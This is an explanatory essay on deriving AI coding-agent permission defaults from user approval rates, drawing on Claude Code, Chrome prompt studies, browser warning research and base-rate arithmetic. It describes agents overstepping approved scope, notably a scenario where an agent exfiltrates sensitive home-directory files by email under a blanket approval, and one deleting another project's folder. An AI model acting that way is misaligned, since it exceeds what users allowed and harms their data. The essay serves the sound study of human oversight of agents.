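# Setting AI safety defaults from what users approve

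## What does it mean to set a safety default from users' approvals?

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on someone's computer. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start a test, install a program or delete a folder. In a cautious setup, the agent shows the user each shell command and waits for approval before running it. Users approve almost every time. The company that makes the agent can see this in its records, and eventually it has to decide whether the agent should keep asking.

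Developers set a safety default from users' approvals when they remove a permission request because users nearly always say yes. The practice is older than AI agents. Microsoft cut back the permission prompts in Windows on similar evidence in 2009. Agents have made the practice a pressing issue because they can produce more requests in an hour than most programs do in a month.

A *safety default* is the level of restriction or checking that applies unless someone changes it, so it applies to everyone who never opens the settings. A *permission prompt* asks a user to allow or refuse one action before it happens. The *approval rate* is the share of permission prompts that users allow. An *allow rule* is a stored instruction that lets a type of action run without a prompt, such as every command that begins with "npm test", which runs the tests of a JavaScript project. The *catch rate* is the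 share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or automated, refuses. A user who allows 97 requests out of 100 has an approval rate of 97%, but their catch rate depends on whether the three requests they refused were dangerous or harmless.

### Four routes from an approval to a default

The most visible way to set a default from users' approvals is for the developer's staff to read usage data and change the setting that the product ships with. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, is a recent example. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing default as purposefully conservative. That default required the user's approval for every file write and every command in Bash, a common shell. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in a mode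 where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews commands in the user's place. One reason it gave was that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

Anthropic took so high a rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, not as a vote, and it based the change mainly on tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. The same figure can support two different arguments for fewer prompts. One is that users approve nearly everything because they are content with what the agent does, and the other is that they have stopped reading. The second argument requires something else to catch bad commands, whereas if the approvals were informed, perhaps nothing has to replace the prompts.

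Users also loosen the setting themselves, often without thinking of it as a setting. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a prompt for the command that runs a project's tests. It offers a plain yes, a yes that stops the agent from asking about similar commands again, a yes that switches the session to auto mode, and a no. If the user picks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file, and the rule holds for later sessions anywhere in that project. Approvals to edit files lapse when the session ends. Each saved rule covers only one user's work on one project, but a developer can count such rules across all its users and cite the count as grounds for changing the default setting, as Anthropic did in August.

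Rules that come from users' clicks are different from rules users write deliberately. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates approving actions from writing rules. Every participant in the experiment supervised the same simulated day of an assistant's work. Some approved each action as it came, some had a model review each action, and some wrote standing rules before the assistant began. Someone writing rules in advance has to think about a class of actions and has no half-finished job waiting, while someone clicking "don't ask again" is looking at one command and wants to get on with the job.

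A developer can also use many users' permission decisions to build a model that predicts the next one, so that the user need not answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which pieces of personal data an imagined assistant could share in a range of situations, from finance to fitness. They then combined a language model, which read a person's earlier answers, with collaborative filtering, which draws on the decisions of people with similar records, as many film recommendations do. The combined system matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. Without any earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries improved it by 10.8%. The no-history case matters most for defaults, because a new user has made no decisions yet and the model's guess takes the place of a preset setting.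 These figures measure how often the system agreed with people's choices, not whether those choices were safe.

A chatbot may have no permission prompt or setting to change. Instead, the developer trains the model on users' ratings, which shape how readily it cautions, declines or contradicts users by default. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree and flatter, and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating is an approval only in a loose sense, because it comes after the answer, whereas a permission comes before the act, and a user who presses thumbs-up may not know that this helps set how the model treats other people. Still, as in the coding case, the developer treats signs that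 people liked something as a reason to supply more of it to everyone.

### What a choice reveals

All of these routes rely on *revealed preference*, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a radical form of it that defines preference by choice and drops any reference to states of mind. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. This definition usually comes with a consistency condition. Someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y and leave X when choosing from another set that contains both.

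When a coding agent's prompt offers only yes and no, a yes shows that the user would rather have this command run than not. It doesn't show whether the user wants to see the next prompt, because going without prompts wasn't an option. Claude Code's prompt often does offer that option, as "don't ask again". Under the definition, a user who chooses the plain yes instead has ranked a single approval at least as high as a lasting one. Taken literally, the definition then treats every such approval as a decision to keep being asked, which is an awkward result.

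Hardly anyone would take the approvals literally. It seems more likely that the user wanted the tests to run and pressed whatever made them run. But a developer who says so has given up the literal reading and is explaining approvals by what the user was thinking. The developer will then find it hard to reject other explanations of the same kind, including ones that make the approvals count for less.

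The most common of these involves belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers who hold that preferences are states of mind point out that most choices depend on what people expect to happen as well as on what they want. Suppose a user allows a command that deletes a folder called "build", believing that it holds only files the computer can regenerate, but a colleague has been keeping notes there. The user approved the command because of a false belief about the folder, so we can't conclude that they were indifferent to the notes.

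Economists draw a similar distinction in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, where Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They note that economists nearly always assume the two coincide, which is sometimes sensible, and identify five circumstances that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and harms come at different times. Approving a shell command fits at least three of these. The commands are terse and hard to read, most users have never lost a production database to one, and dismissing the prompt brings immediate relief, while any damage comes later. This doesn't prove that users approve against their own interests, but it does mean a developer can't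 assume that approvals match interests.

### The case for learning from approvals

The case for the practice is still a good one. Users know their projects, including which folders matter and which are scratch space, and they have to deal with every interruption. The developer's staff know none of this about any particular user. They were guessing when they set the original default, probably with the worst outcome in mind. Months of decisions by people doing real work are better information than that guess, and a developer who ignores them is claiming to know those people's business better than they do.

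Interruptions also burden users, and the approval rate limits how much benefit prompts can bring in return. Let p be the chance that a prompted action is dangerous, c the catch rate, H the harm that the action would do, and t the burden of one interruption. A prompt is worthwhile when p × c × H is greater than t. Users stop nothing when they approve, so an approval rate of 97% means that p × c is at most 3%. This limit holds whether or not users read the prompts carefully, which makes it a stronger argument than the appeal to what users want.

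Asking for approval too often can also make users less safe. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, warn that after enough requests people stop reading them carefully. Other users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways Claude Code's users did this. They could use a sandbox, which isolates the agent but takes work to configure, or a flag that turns off every permission check. Many also saved blanket allow rules for convenience. A strict default that drives people to switch off all checking protects them less than a milder one they would keep. The milder default should therefore be compared with what users actually do under the strict one, which may be very different from what its designers intended.

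What most users would choose is a familiar standard for setting defaults. When a contract is silent on a point, courts commonly fill the gap with the term most parties would have agreed to had they thought about it. A related rule of thumb is to choose the default that the fewest people opt out of. Some default has to apply, so keeping the strict setting is as much a decision by the developer as loosening it. Under the majority standard, a developer who keeps the strict setting when users allow nearly everything has to justify that decision. The study by Wu and colleagues gives this standard some support, since participants often made similar decisions about sharing data. A single default could therefore suit many people, at least in imagined situations.

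Results offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, so it is hard to tell how much the two changes are related. Employees of the company that builds the agent are also not typical users.

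### What the decision turns on

Whether the coding agent's developer should act on its approval figures depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Users might approve an action because they are in a hurry, misread the command, or are influenced by the order of the options on the screen, rather than because they prefer it. If so, respect for users is a much weaker reason to set the default from their approvals, since the developer would be deferring to something users never decided.

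Approvals do not measure risk, because even a sincere yes only expresses what the user wants, and the user may know little about what the command can do. In the inequality above, the approval rate limits p × c, how often prompts stop something dangerous, but not H, the size of the harm. Suppose an interruption takes ten seconds and a bad command would destroy a month of work, about 160 hours. The prompt then saves as much time as it takes if it stops one such command in every 57,600 requests, so it might be worth keeping even if users approve 99.99% of requests. For a command that only lists the files in a folder, the prompt might not be worth keeping even at an approval rate of 60%.

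A new default may also change the approvals that come after it. Once the agent stops asking about a type of command, users no longer get the chance to refuse one, and the developer's records fill up with commands that ran without complaint. People who join later have never known the stricter setting. If what most people choose depends on the default they started with, then the majority standard is circular, because later data will partly reflect the developer's own last decision.

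## How do systems turn past approvals into permissions?

An approval is one person's consent to one action. The next request is nearly always a little different, and may involve another file, website or user. Any system that reuses approvals therefore has to decide which later requests are similar enough for an earlier approval to cover. Some researchers try to predict each user's answer from earlier ones. Google's Chrome browser pools the answers of millions of people, while coding agents mostly store a pattern and allow any request that matches it.

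### Predicting a person's answer

Wu and colleagues built their prediction system from a study in which participants trained an imaginary assistant. With a language model's help, the researchers drew up 65 possible requests for such an assistant and identified the data each one needed. For each piece of data, participants chose one of four answers: always share it, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions also included data the assistant didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

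The collaborative filtering half of the system starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each request, meaning one kind of data in one situation. A cell records whether that participant shared the data or withheld it. Many cells are empty because each person answered only some of the questions, and the system predicts the missing answers. It gives every participant and every request a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists so that people who answered alike end up with similar ones. To predict whether someone would give a travel tool their passport number, it multiplies their list by the request's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A total above a set threshold counts as a yes. The method can't make predictions about a kind of data that no participant has been asked about, since the table has no column for it.

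The prompt for the language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, gives one participant's age range, education and attitudes to privacy and AI, then lists their earlier decisions with the query, data and tool involved. The model returns a decision on a new request and a confidence score. It can handle unfamiliar kinds of data but has only one person's history, so the combined system adds the collaborative filter's most confident predictions to the prompt. Accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues also added the less confident predictions.

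Combining the methods helped only slightly. Collaborative filtering alone matched 83.3% of decisions and the language model alone matched 84.4%, compared with 85.1% for the two together. The combined system reached 94.4% on requests where its confidence was high, but these were only 25.9% of the total. A product that acted only on high-confidence predictions would still have to ask the user about the other three quarters.

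Wu and colleagues scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers, which were probably less than half of those they collected. When the assistant asked for data it needed, participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%. In the remaining cases they wanted to be asked again, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well a system could handle those cases.

Of the 7,563 decisions in the scored set, 5,244 were "always share". A system that shared everything would have matched participants' decisions 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the combined system did without any history (66.9%).

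| Method | Agreement with participants | "Never share" answers overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 69.3% | 100% |
| Combined system, no history | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Combined system, history from 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Combined system, full history | 85.1% | 15.2% |

For a new user, prediction makes about as many mistakes as the most permissive default would, but it far less often shares something the person wanted to keep private. Even with a user's full history, the system would override about one refusal in seven.

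Some people are also much harder to predict than others. One participant was generally willing to share data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social ones. The system's predictions matched that person's choices only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied the person's habits from one group of tasks to the other.

A more basic problem is that participants' own answers often didn't match what the assistant needed. Wu and colleagues counted a decision as over-permissioning when someone shared data the task did not require, and as under-permissioning when they withheld data it did. Nine in ten participants over-shared on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and only 3.0% never did. Under-sharing was less common overall, though participants withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases. They over-shared most often when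 the data sounded harmless, such as the name of a workspace, which they over-shared 88.9% of the time. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it in about 78% of cases.

Some of this over-sharing doesn't matter, since someone may reasonably not care who knows the name of their workspace. But a system that copied these participants perfectly would score 100% while repeating their mistakes.

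### Pooling refusals in Chrome

Chrome's handling of notification requests shows that learning from users' decisions can also make a default stricter. Websites can ask permission to send notifications, messages that appear even when the site is closed. In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 800 million responses to these requests from over 300 million users. People allowed only 10% of requests on desktop and 21% on Android phones. The Google researchers concluded that most of the requests were unwanted interruptions.

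Chrome responded with a quieter prompt. The ordinary prompt asks the user to allow or block notifications, and on Android the user had to deal with it before they could continue reading. The quiet prompt is a small crossed-out bell or a narrow bar, which indicates that Chrome has already blocked the notifications. Under either prompt, notifications stay off if the user does nothing, but the quiet one doesn't ask them directly, so anyone who wants notifications has to notice the block and click on the bell or bar to undo it.

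Chrome originally showed the quiet prompt automatically in two cases, according to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024). The first was when a site's approval rate was among the lowest 5% of all sites. The second was when a user had refused three notification requests in a row within 28 days, even if the requests came from different sites. In the first case, other people's refusals determine what a first-time visitor sees, much as a developer's approval figures determine the starting mode for a new user of a coding agent.

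Google applied the site trigger only if a site had shown at least 1,000 prompts in the previous 28 days and more than 49% of the people who made a definite choice had blocked it. Prompts that users ignored or closed didn't count, because the reason was unclear. Chrome also kept showing the ordinary prompt to a random 30% of visitors to each listed site, so there was still evidence that could get the site off the list if it started asking at better moments.

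For ten days in March 2020, Google tested the triggers on more than 40 million users, half of whom saw only ordinary prompts. On Android, the quiet prompts lowered the average user's refusal rate from 56.1% to 38.5% and the share of requests allowed from 20.1% to 19.1%. Most of the drop in refusals came from people ignoring requests instead, and the share ignored rose from 4% to 20%. On desktop, refusals fell from 14.5% to 11.5% and approvals from 10% to 9.8%.

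The quiet prompt itself can greatly reduce approvals. In an earlier pilot with users of Chrome's beta version, Google used it for every notification request, and approvals fell by 79% on desktop and 89% on Android with the designs it later adopted. Bilogrevic and colleagues suggest that beta users may behave differently from other users. The simpler explanation for the small loss in the larger test is that Chrome showed the quiet prompt only where people were already likely to refuse.

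That caution also limited how much the prompt could help. The site trigger affected only 1–3% of notification requests. The three-refusals trigger applied to 14% of desktop users and then quieted every later request they received, however different the site. Chrome therefore replaced the three-refusals trigger with a prediction model that runs on the user's device. The model uses how often the person has recently allowed, blocked, closed or ignored prompts, how many they have seen, and whether they clicked or typed just before the request appeared. It applies only to people who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in 28 days.

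On desktop, Chrome used this model for 43% of notification requests and quieted 96% of those. Users allowed about 1% of the quieted requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99% precision. They acknowledge that this figure reflects whether people were able to allow a request as well as whether they wanted to. In their survey of about 13,000 Chrome users, 51% had not noticed the quiet prompt. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request in front of them, and only 40% picked a useful first step for doing so. Only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but they suggest that not every user who didn't click meant to refuse.

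Ordinary prompts are a better test of the model's predictions because people can see what they are being asked. Google trained the model to predict answers to these prompts correctly at least 95% of the time. Chrome also calculates each person's history only from ordinary prompts, so someone who never notices the quiet ones doesn't build up a record of ignoring requests.

Chrome has occasionally revoked permissions that users had already given. In December 2022 its developers identified the 30 most disruptive sites on desktop and the 30 most disruptive on mobile, judging by how many notifications each site sent that people never opened, and revoked those sites' existing permissions. An approval rate could not have supported that decision, because it doesn't measure what sites do after users grant permission.

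### Saving a decision as a rule

If Chrome wrongly blocks a site, the user misses some notifications and can turn them on later, but a coding agent that wrongly allows a command may do damage that nobody can undo. That risk is one reason to prefer a stored rule to a prediction, since a rule gives the same result every time and the user can read it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems for agents, describes two, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that save the user's decision and apply it mechanically to later requests.

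The difficulty is deciding how broadly to write the rule. If it covers only the exact command that the user approved, it will rarely apply again, because agents keep changing details such as the names of temporary files. Agents that work in a command line therefore allow patterns with a wildcard, a symbol that matches any text. Suppose a user approves a "find" command that lists the log files in a project, and then saves a rule for everything that begins with "find". The same command with "-delete" added at the end also matches the rule, so it would erase every file it would otherwise have listed, without prompting the user.

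Software can now also suggest such rules. The how-to page *Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?* describes a Claude Code feature that scans a user's past sessions for commands that look safe but have repeatedly caused prompts. It then lists allow rules, most useful first, for the user to paste into a settings file. The page recommends running it again every few weeks. Past prompts are a good guide to which rules would prevent the most interruptions, but a poorer guide to what else those rules would allow, because the history contains only commands the agent has already tried.

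The same problem arises, often more severely, when an agent uses outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to email, files and other services, because "always allow" often applies to a whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for file search. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory. It finds sensitive files, compresses them and emails them out with an email tool the user had also approved, all without a prompt. Restricting the rule to the sales project wouldn't have helped, because that only controls where the agent must be working when it uses the tool, and the tool could still search anywhere.

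ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues built in response, attaches each approval to a boundary. It describes every action by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new action a falls within an approved boundary b only if it stays inside on all four:

source(a) ⊆ source(b), destination(a) ⊆ destination(b), sensitivity(a) ⊆ sensitivity(b), effects(a) ⊆ effects(b)

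Here ⊆ means "is no broader than". If the user has allowed reading within the sales folder, a search in a subfolder goes ahead. A search of the home directory goes beyond the allowed source, and a deletion goes beyond the allowed effects, so either one brings up a new prompt. The prompt offers several scopes, such as this file only or the whole folder, and ConLeash saves the user's choice. Users can also set absolute limits in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers. Later approvals don't override these limits. ConLeash uses a language model to classify each action and fixed logic to decide whether it can go ahead.

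Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their own definition, 291 of these calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and blanket "always allow" rules caught none. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers used its notion of a boundary to decide which calls went too far, and auto mode looks for dangerous actions, not unapproved ones. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, but in one, an agent deleted a folder in a different project from the one it was working on, which a user might want to know about.

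ConLeash still relies on the user to choose a sensible scope. In a study with 16 participants, 13 said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to stop the prompts. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under ordinary tool-wide prompts. Each of those permissions was narrower than a tool-wide one, but there were more of them, and a user in a hurry can pick the widest scope on the list as easily as the narrowest.

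Janus, a testbed that Brigham and colleagues published in 2026, includes an assistant that turns one of the user's decisions into a broader rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that, in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

People seem to sense this when they write rules in advance. In that paper's experiment, participants set one rule each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. ConLeash's participants were much more willing to commit themselves, perhaps because they were responding to a particular request and could fit the permission to it. The paper suggests a compromise along those lines. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system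 could propose a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about everyone else.

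## What does clicking through a warning say about the danger?

Systems that count approvals, predict them or save them as rules all depend on the quality of the original approvals. The best evidence on that quality comes from web browsers, because researchers have studied for about two decades how people respond to warnings that a page may be dangerous. The *click-through rate* is the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue. It resembles an approval rate, except that browsers show warnings only when something looks wrong, while a cautious coding agent asks about every shell command.

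### Twenty-five million browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how users of Chrome and Mozilla Firefox responded to 25.4 million warnings over about two months. These users had agreed to share usage statistics and were responding to real warnings on their own computers. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found that people ignored warnings, but in one of them more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through.

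The warnings were of three types. A malware warning means a page may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means it may be an imitation built to steal passwords. Both browsers based these two types on Google's list of dangerous sites, and nearly all of these warnings were correct. A certificate warning concerns the digital document that proves a site's identity, and it means the browser can't confirm it has a private connection to the right site. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire, and browsers usually can't distinguish between the two.

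| Type of warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people were most likely to continue past the type of warning that was most often a false alarm, so their clicks reflected the danger to some extent. Chrome's users continued past certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox's, which is harder to explain by danger. The Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings shown to users of a pre-release version, but Akhawe and Felt found several causes for the gap that had nothing to do with how careful people were.

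One reason for the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates was that Chrome didn't let users continue to some important sites, such as PayPal. Firefox mostly did, so its figures included more warnings that people had good reason to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Another reason was that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue to a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone meets two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times, Firefox records one click-through in two warnings, or 50%. Chrome records nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behavior. Coding agents that save allow rules have the same problem, because their approval rates depend partly on which requests the saved rules have already removed from the count.

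Technical users' clicks weren't a better guide to the danger either. On Firefox, Linux users continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks. A developer of coding agents, whose users are mostly programmers, shouldn't assume that those users' approvals are better informed than other people's.

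Decision times suggest that many people barely read the certificate warnings. In Chrome, 47% of users who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took 3.5 seconds. The most common error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, had a click-through rate of 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and people dismissed it fastest. Akhawe and Felt took the speed as a sign of fatigue, but they also pointed out that a site with an unrecognised issuer produces the same warning on every visit, whereas an expired certificate may come as a surprise. Some users were clearly paying attention, since 21.3% of those who reached Firefox's final confirmation box unticked the option to remember their decision.

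### Obeying a warning without understanding it

If a high click-through rate means that people don't understand the danger, a clearer warning should lower it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested this idea in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) while redesigning Chrome's certificate warning. (SSL is the older name for the encryption that certificates support.) They replaced the technical wording with one plain sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. They also gave the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link to continue behind the word "Advanced".

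Short surveys, which drew 7,537 responses, tested how well people understood the warning. One question asked whether ignoring it while checking email might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the email. The second answer is correct, and the share of people who chose it rose from 37.7% with the old wording to 49.2% with the new, which is about what guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements under either wording, and most people thought everything was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

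Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings and recorded over 4,000 responses to each. Users heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time. The new wording alone raised this to 32.1%, and the new wording and design together raised it to 58.3%. When Google released the redesign to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

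Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, but random assignment should have made the danger about the same in every group. The click-through rate fell from 69% to 42% anyway, mainly because of a button and a hidden link. Anyone who judged the danger from clicks alone would have concluded that certificate errors had become much more serious.

Refusals can be just as uninformed. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a small qualitative study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, reports that no participant continued past a certificate warning. One woman said she would click the link to continue, but when the researchers asked what the link did, she didn't know. She then pressed the button that took her back to safety. Another participant chose that button after her mother read both options aloud. One man said he would accept a different warning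 if it were green. A browser's records would not distinguish the two women's refusals from those of someone who understood the threat.

### How attention wears off

People pay less attention to a signal when they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time, held people's attention better.

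In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether attention recovers overnight and whether its loss affects what people do, which a single session in a scanner can't show. They first scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software images. The average number of points on which their eyes settled fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered between days, but not enough to cancel the decline.

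The second experiment ran for three weeks on participants' own Android phones. Vance and colleagues built an app store, told 102 students that it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app required. Students were not supposed to install apps that required any of four permissions, including deleting the user's photos and recording audio at any time. They had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they started, and were warned in the instructions that they could lose their course credit if they installed too many of the prohibited apps.

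At the start, participants rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same style of warning and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing appearance. Because the researchers had planted the risky requests, these percentages show what share of them participants caught, which a browser or a coding agent can't normally measure from its own records.

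The 21-point gap between the groups suggests that a good part of the decline came from people no longer looking properly, since a change of colour or an animation would hardly have corrected a belief that the apps were harmless. Some participants may also have come to believe that, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who have learned to ignore everyday notifications carry that habit over to security warnings that look similar. If so, users who dismiss other boxes during the day become more likely to dismiss a coding agent's prompt that resembles them.

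Results from browsers in everyday use are less discouraging. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real warning. They gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and the researchers found no dominant failure such as habituation. How often people see warnings may explain much of the difference. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues, while the students in the app-store experiment saw almost five permission warnings a day. Coding agents can prompt users far more often than that, as Windows and hospital drug-alert systems could, so the app-store experiment is probably the better guide to how people respond to coding agents.

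### When ignoring a warning makes sense

*Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) reports that the most common reason users gave Reeder and colleagues for ignoring a certificate warning was that they knew and trusted the site. Often it was their employer's internal site or one of their own. That can be a good reason, since internal sites often have certificates that outside browsers don't recognise. It is a poor reason on a bank's site, because the warning is about a possible attacker between the user and the bank, who could be there however honest the bank is. A well-run bank is also unlikely to have misconfigured its certificate, which makes an attack a more plausible explanation.

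In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that people who reject security advice, including warnings, are behaving rationally. Everyone who follows the advice has to make an effort repeatedly, while the attacks the advice prevents would have harmed few of them. Herley concluded that the effort burdens users far more than the attacks do, and that much of the promised benefit is speculative.

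Certificate warnings suit this argument because so many are false alarms. Wanner (2015), in a note called *Improving SSL Warnings*, reported that Google's researchers attributed the vast majority of certificate errors to mistakes by website owners and very few to attacks. Felt's slides of the same name also list causes on the user's side, such as a computer clock set to the wrong time, antivirus software, or the login page of a public Wi-Fi network.

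If one warning in 1,000 is real and each takes ten seconds to read, someone who reads them all spends nearly three hours for every real attack they meet. That is not worth the time if the typical attack would lead to an hour of phone calls to their bank, but it is if they would lose a month of work. Herley's argument is therefore strongest for frequent warnings about small losses, and much weaker for the rare disasters that permission prompts are supposed to prevent.

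Treating clicks as evidence about the danger assumes that users know roughly how often the danger is real. They learn this mainly from what happens after they click, but an attacker who reads their email over an insecure connection may leave no trace. Users then can't tell the attack from a false alarm, and either one makes them more likely to click through the next warning.

If Herley is right, though, and users have judged the odds correctly, their clicks are less useful as evidence about any particular request. Someone who has sensibly decided that these warnings aren't worth reading will apply that decision to every later prompt. Fifty approvals from that person reflect one opinion about prompts in general, so a developer who counts them as fifty inspected commands badly overestimates how much they know. That opinion may be a good reason to show fewer prompts, but it doesn't help the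 developer choose which ones to drop.

### What an approval rate shows when danger is rare

If dangerous requests were rare, we would learn little about danger from even a perfectly attentive user's approvals. Suppose a coding agent sends users 100,000 approval requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Users refuse 2,900 of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task or they would rather do it another way. The table compares four reviewers, including one who catches every dangerous request and one who catches 13.6%, a figure from research on AI agents.

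| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 100 | 2,900 | 97.00% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers | 13.6 | 2,900 | 97.09% |
| Catches no dangers | 0 | 2,900 | 97.10% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3 | 2,997 | 97.00% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate, but one lets through no dangerous commands and the other lets through 97. To see why, let p again be the share of prompts that are dangerous and c the catch rate, and let f be the share of harmless prompts that users refuse. Then:

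approval rate = 1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

As c goes from zero to one, the approval rate falls by p, which here is a tenth of a percentage point. It would fall by the same amount if users refused 100 more harmless prompts because the agent performed worse that week. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because even with a very precise approval rate from a billion prompts, the developer couldn't tell how many of the refusals were of dangerous commands.

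Habituation would barely show in these figures. If the catch rate fell from 87% to 55%, as it did in the app-store experiment, 32 more dangerous commands would get through in every 100,000 prompts, raising the approval rate by 0.03 percentage points. A similar decline would have been easy to see in the app-store experiment's approval rate, because more than a third of the permission warnings there were risky.

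The same formula explains why Akhawe and Felt could draw firmer conclusions from malware warnings than from certificate warnings. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, so p was close to one and the click-through rate was roughly the share of dangers that users missed. Firefox's rate of 7.2% implies that users turned back from about 93% of dangerous pages, and Chrome's 23.2% implies about 77%. For certificate warnings, p was small and unknown, so Chrome's 70.2% is consistent with users spotting every attack or none.

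This ambiguity makes it hard to say what the right click-through rate would be. Akhawe and Felt describe two views of false certificate warnings. On the first, browsers should always discourage people from continuing, which pressures website owners to fix their certificates, so the ideal rate is 0%. On the second, browsers should help people recognise and dismiss false alarms, so the ideal rate for false alarms is 100%. Akhawe and Felt favoured aiming for 0% overall while removing as many false alarms as possible.

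### What a developer can infer

A high click-through rate shows that something is wrong with a warning. It may produce too many false alarms, its design may encourage people to continue, or people may have stopped reading it. The rate alone doesn't identify the cause, but the browser studies show how to find it. Google's engineers traced individual certificate errors to wrong clocks and Wi-Fi login pages, both of which software can often detect. A randomised trial like the one by Felt and colleagues shows how much the design contributes. Very fast decisions suggest inattention, and researchers can measure the harm it does by using requests they know to be risky, like those in the app store.

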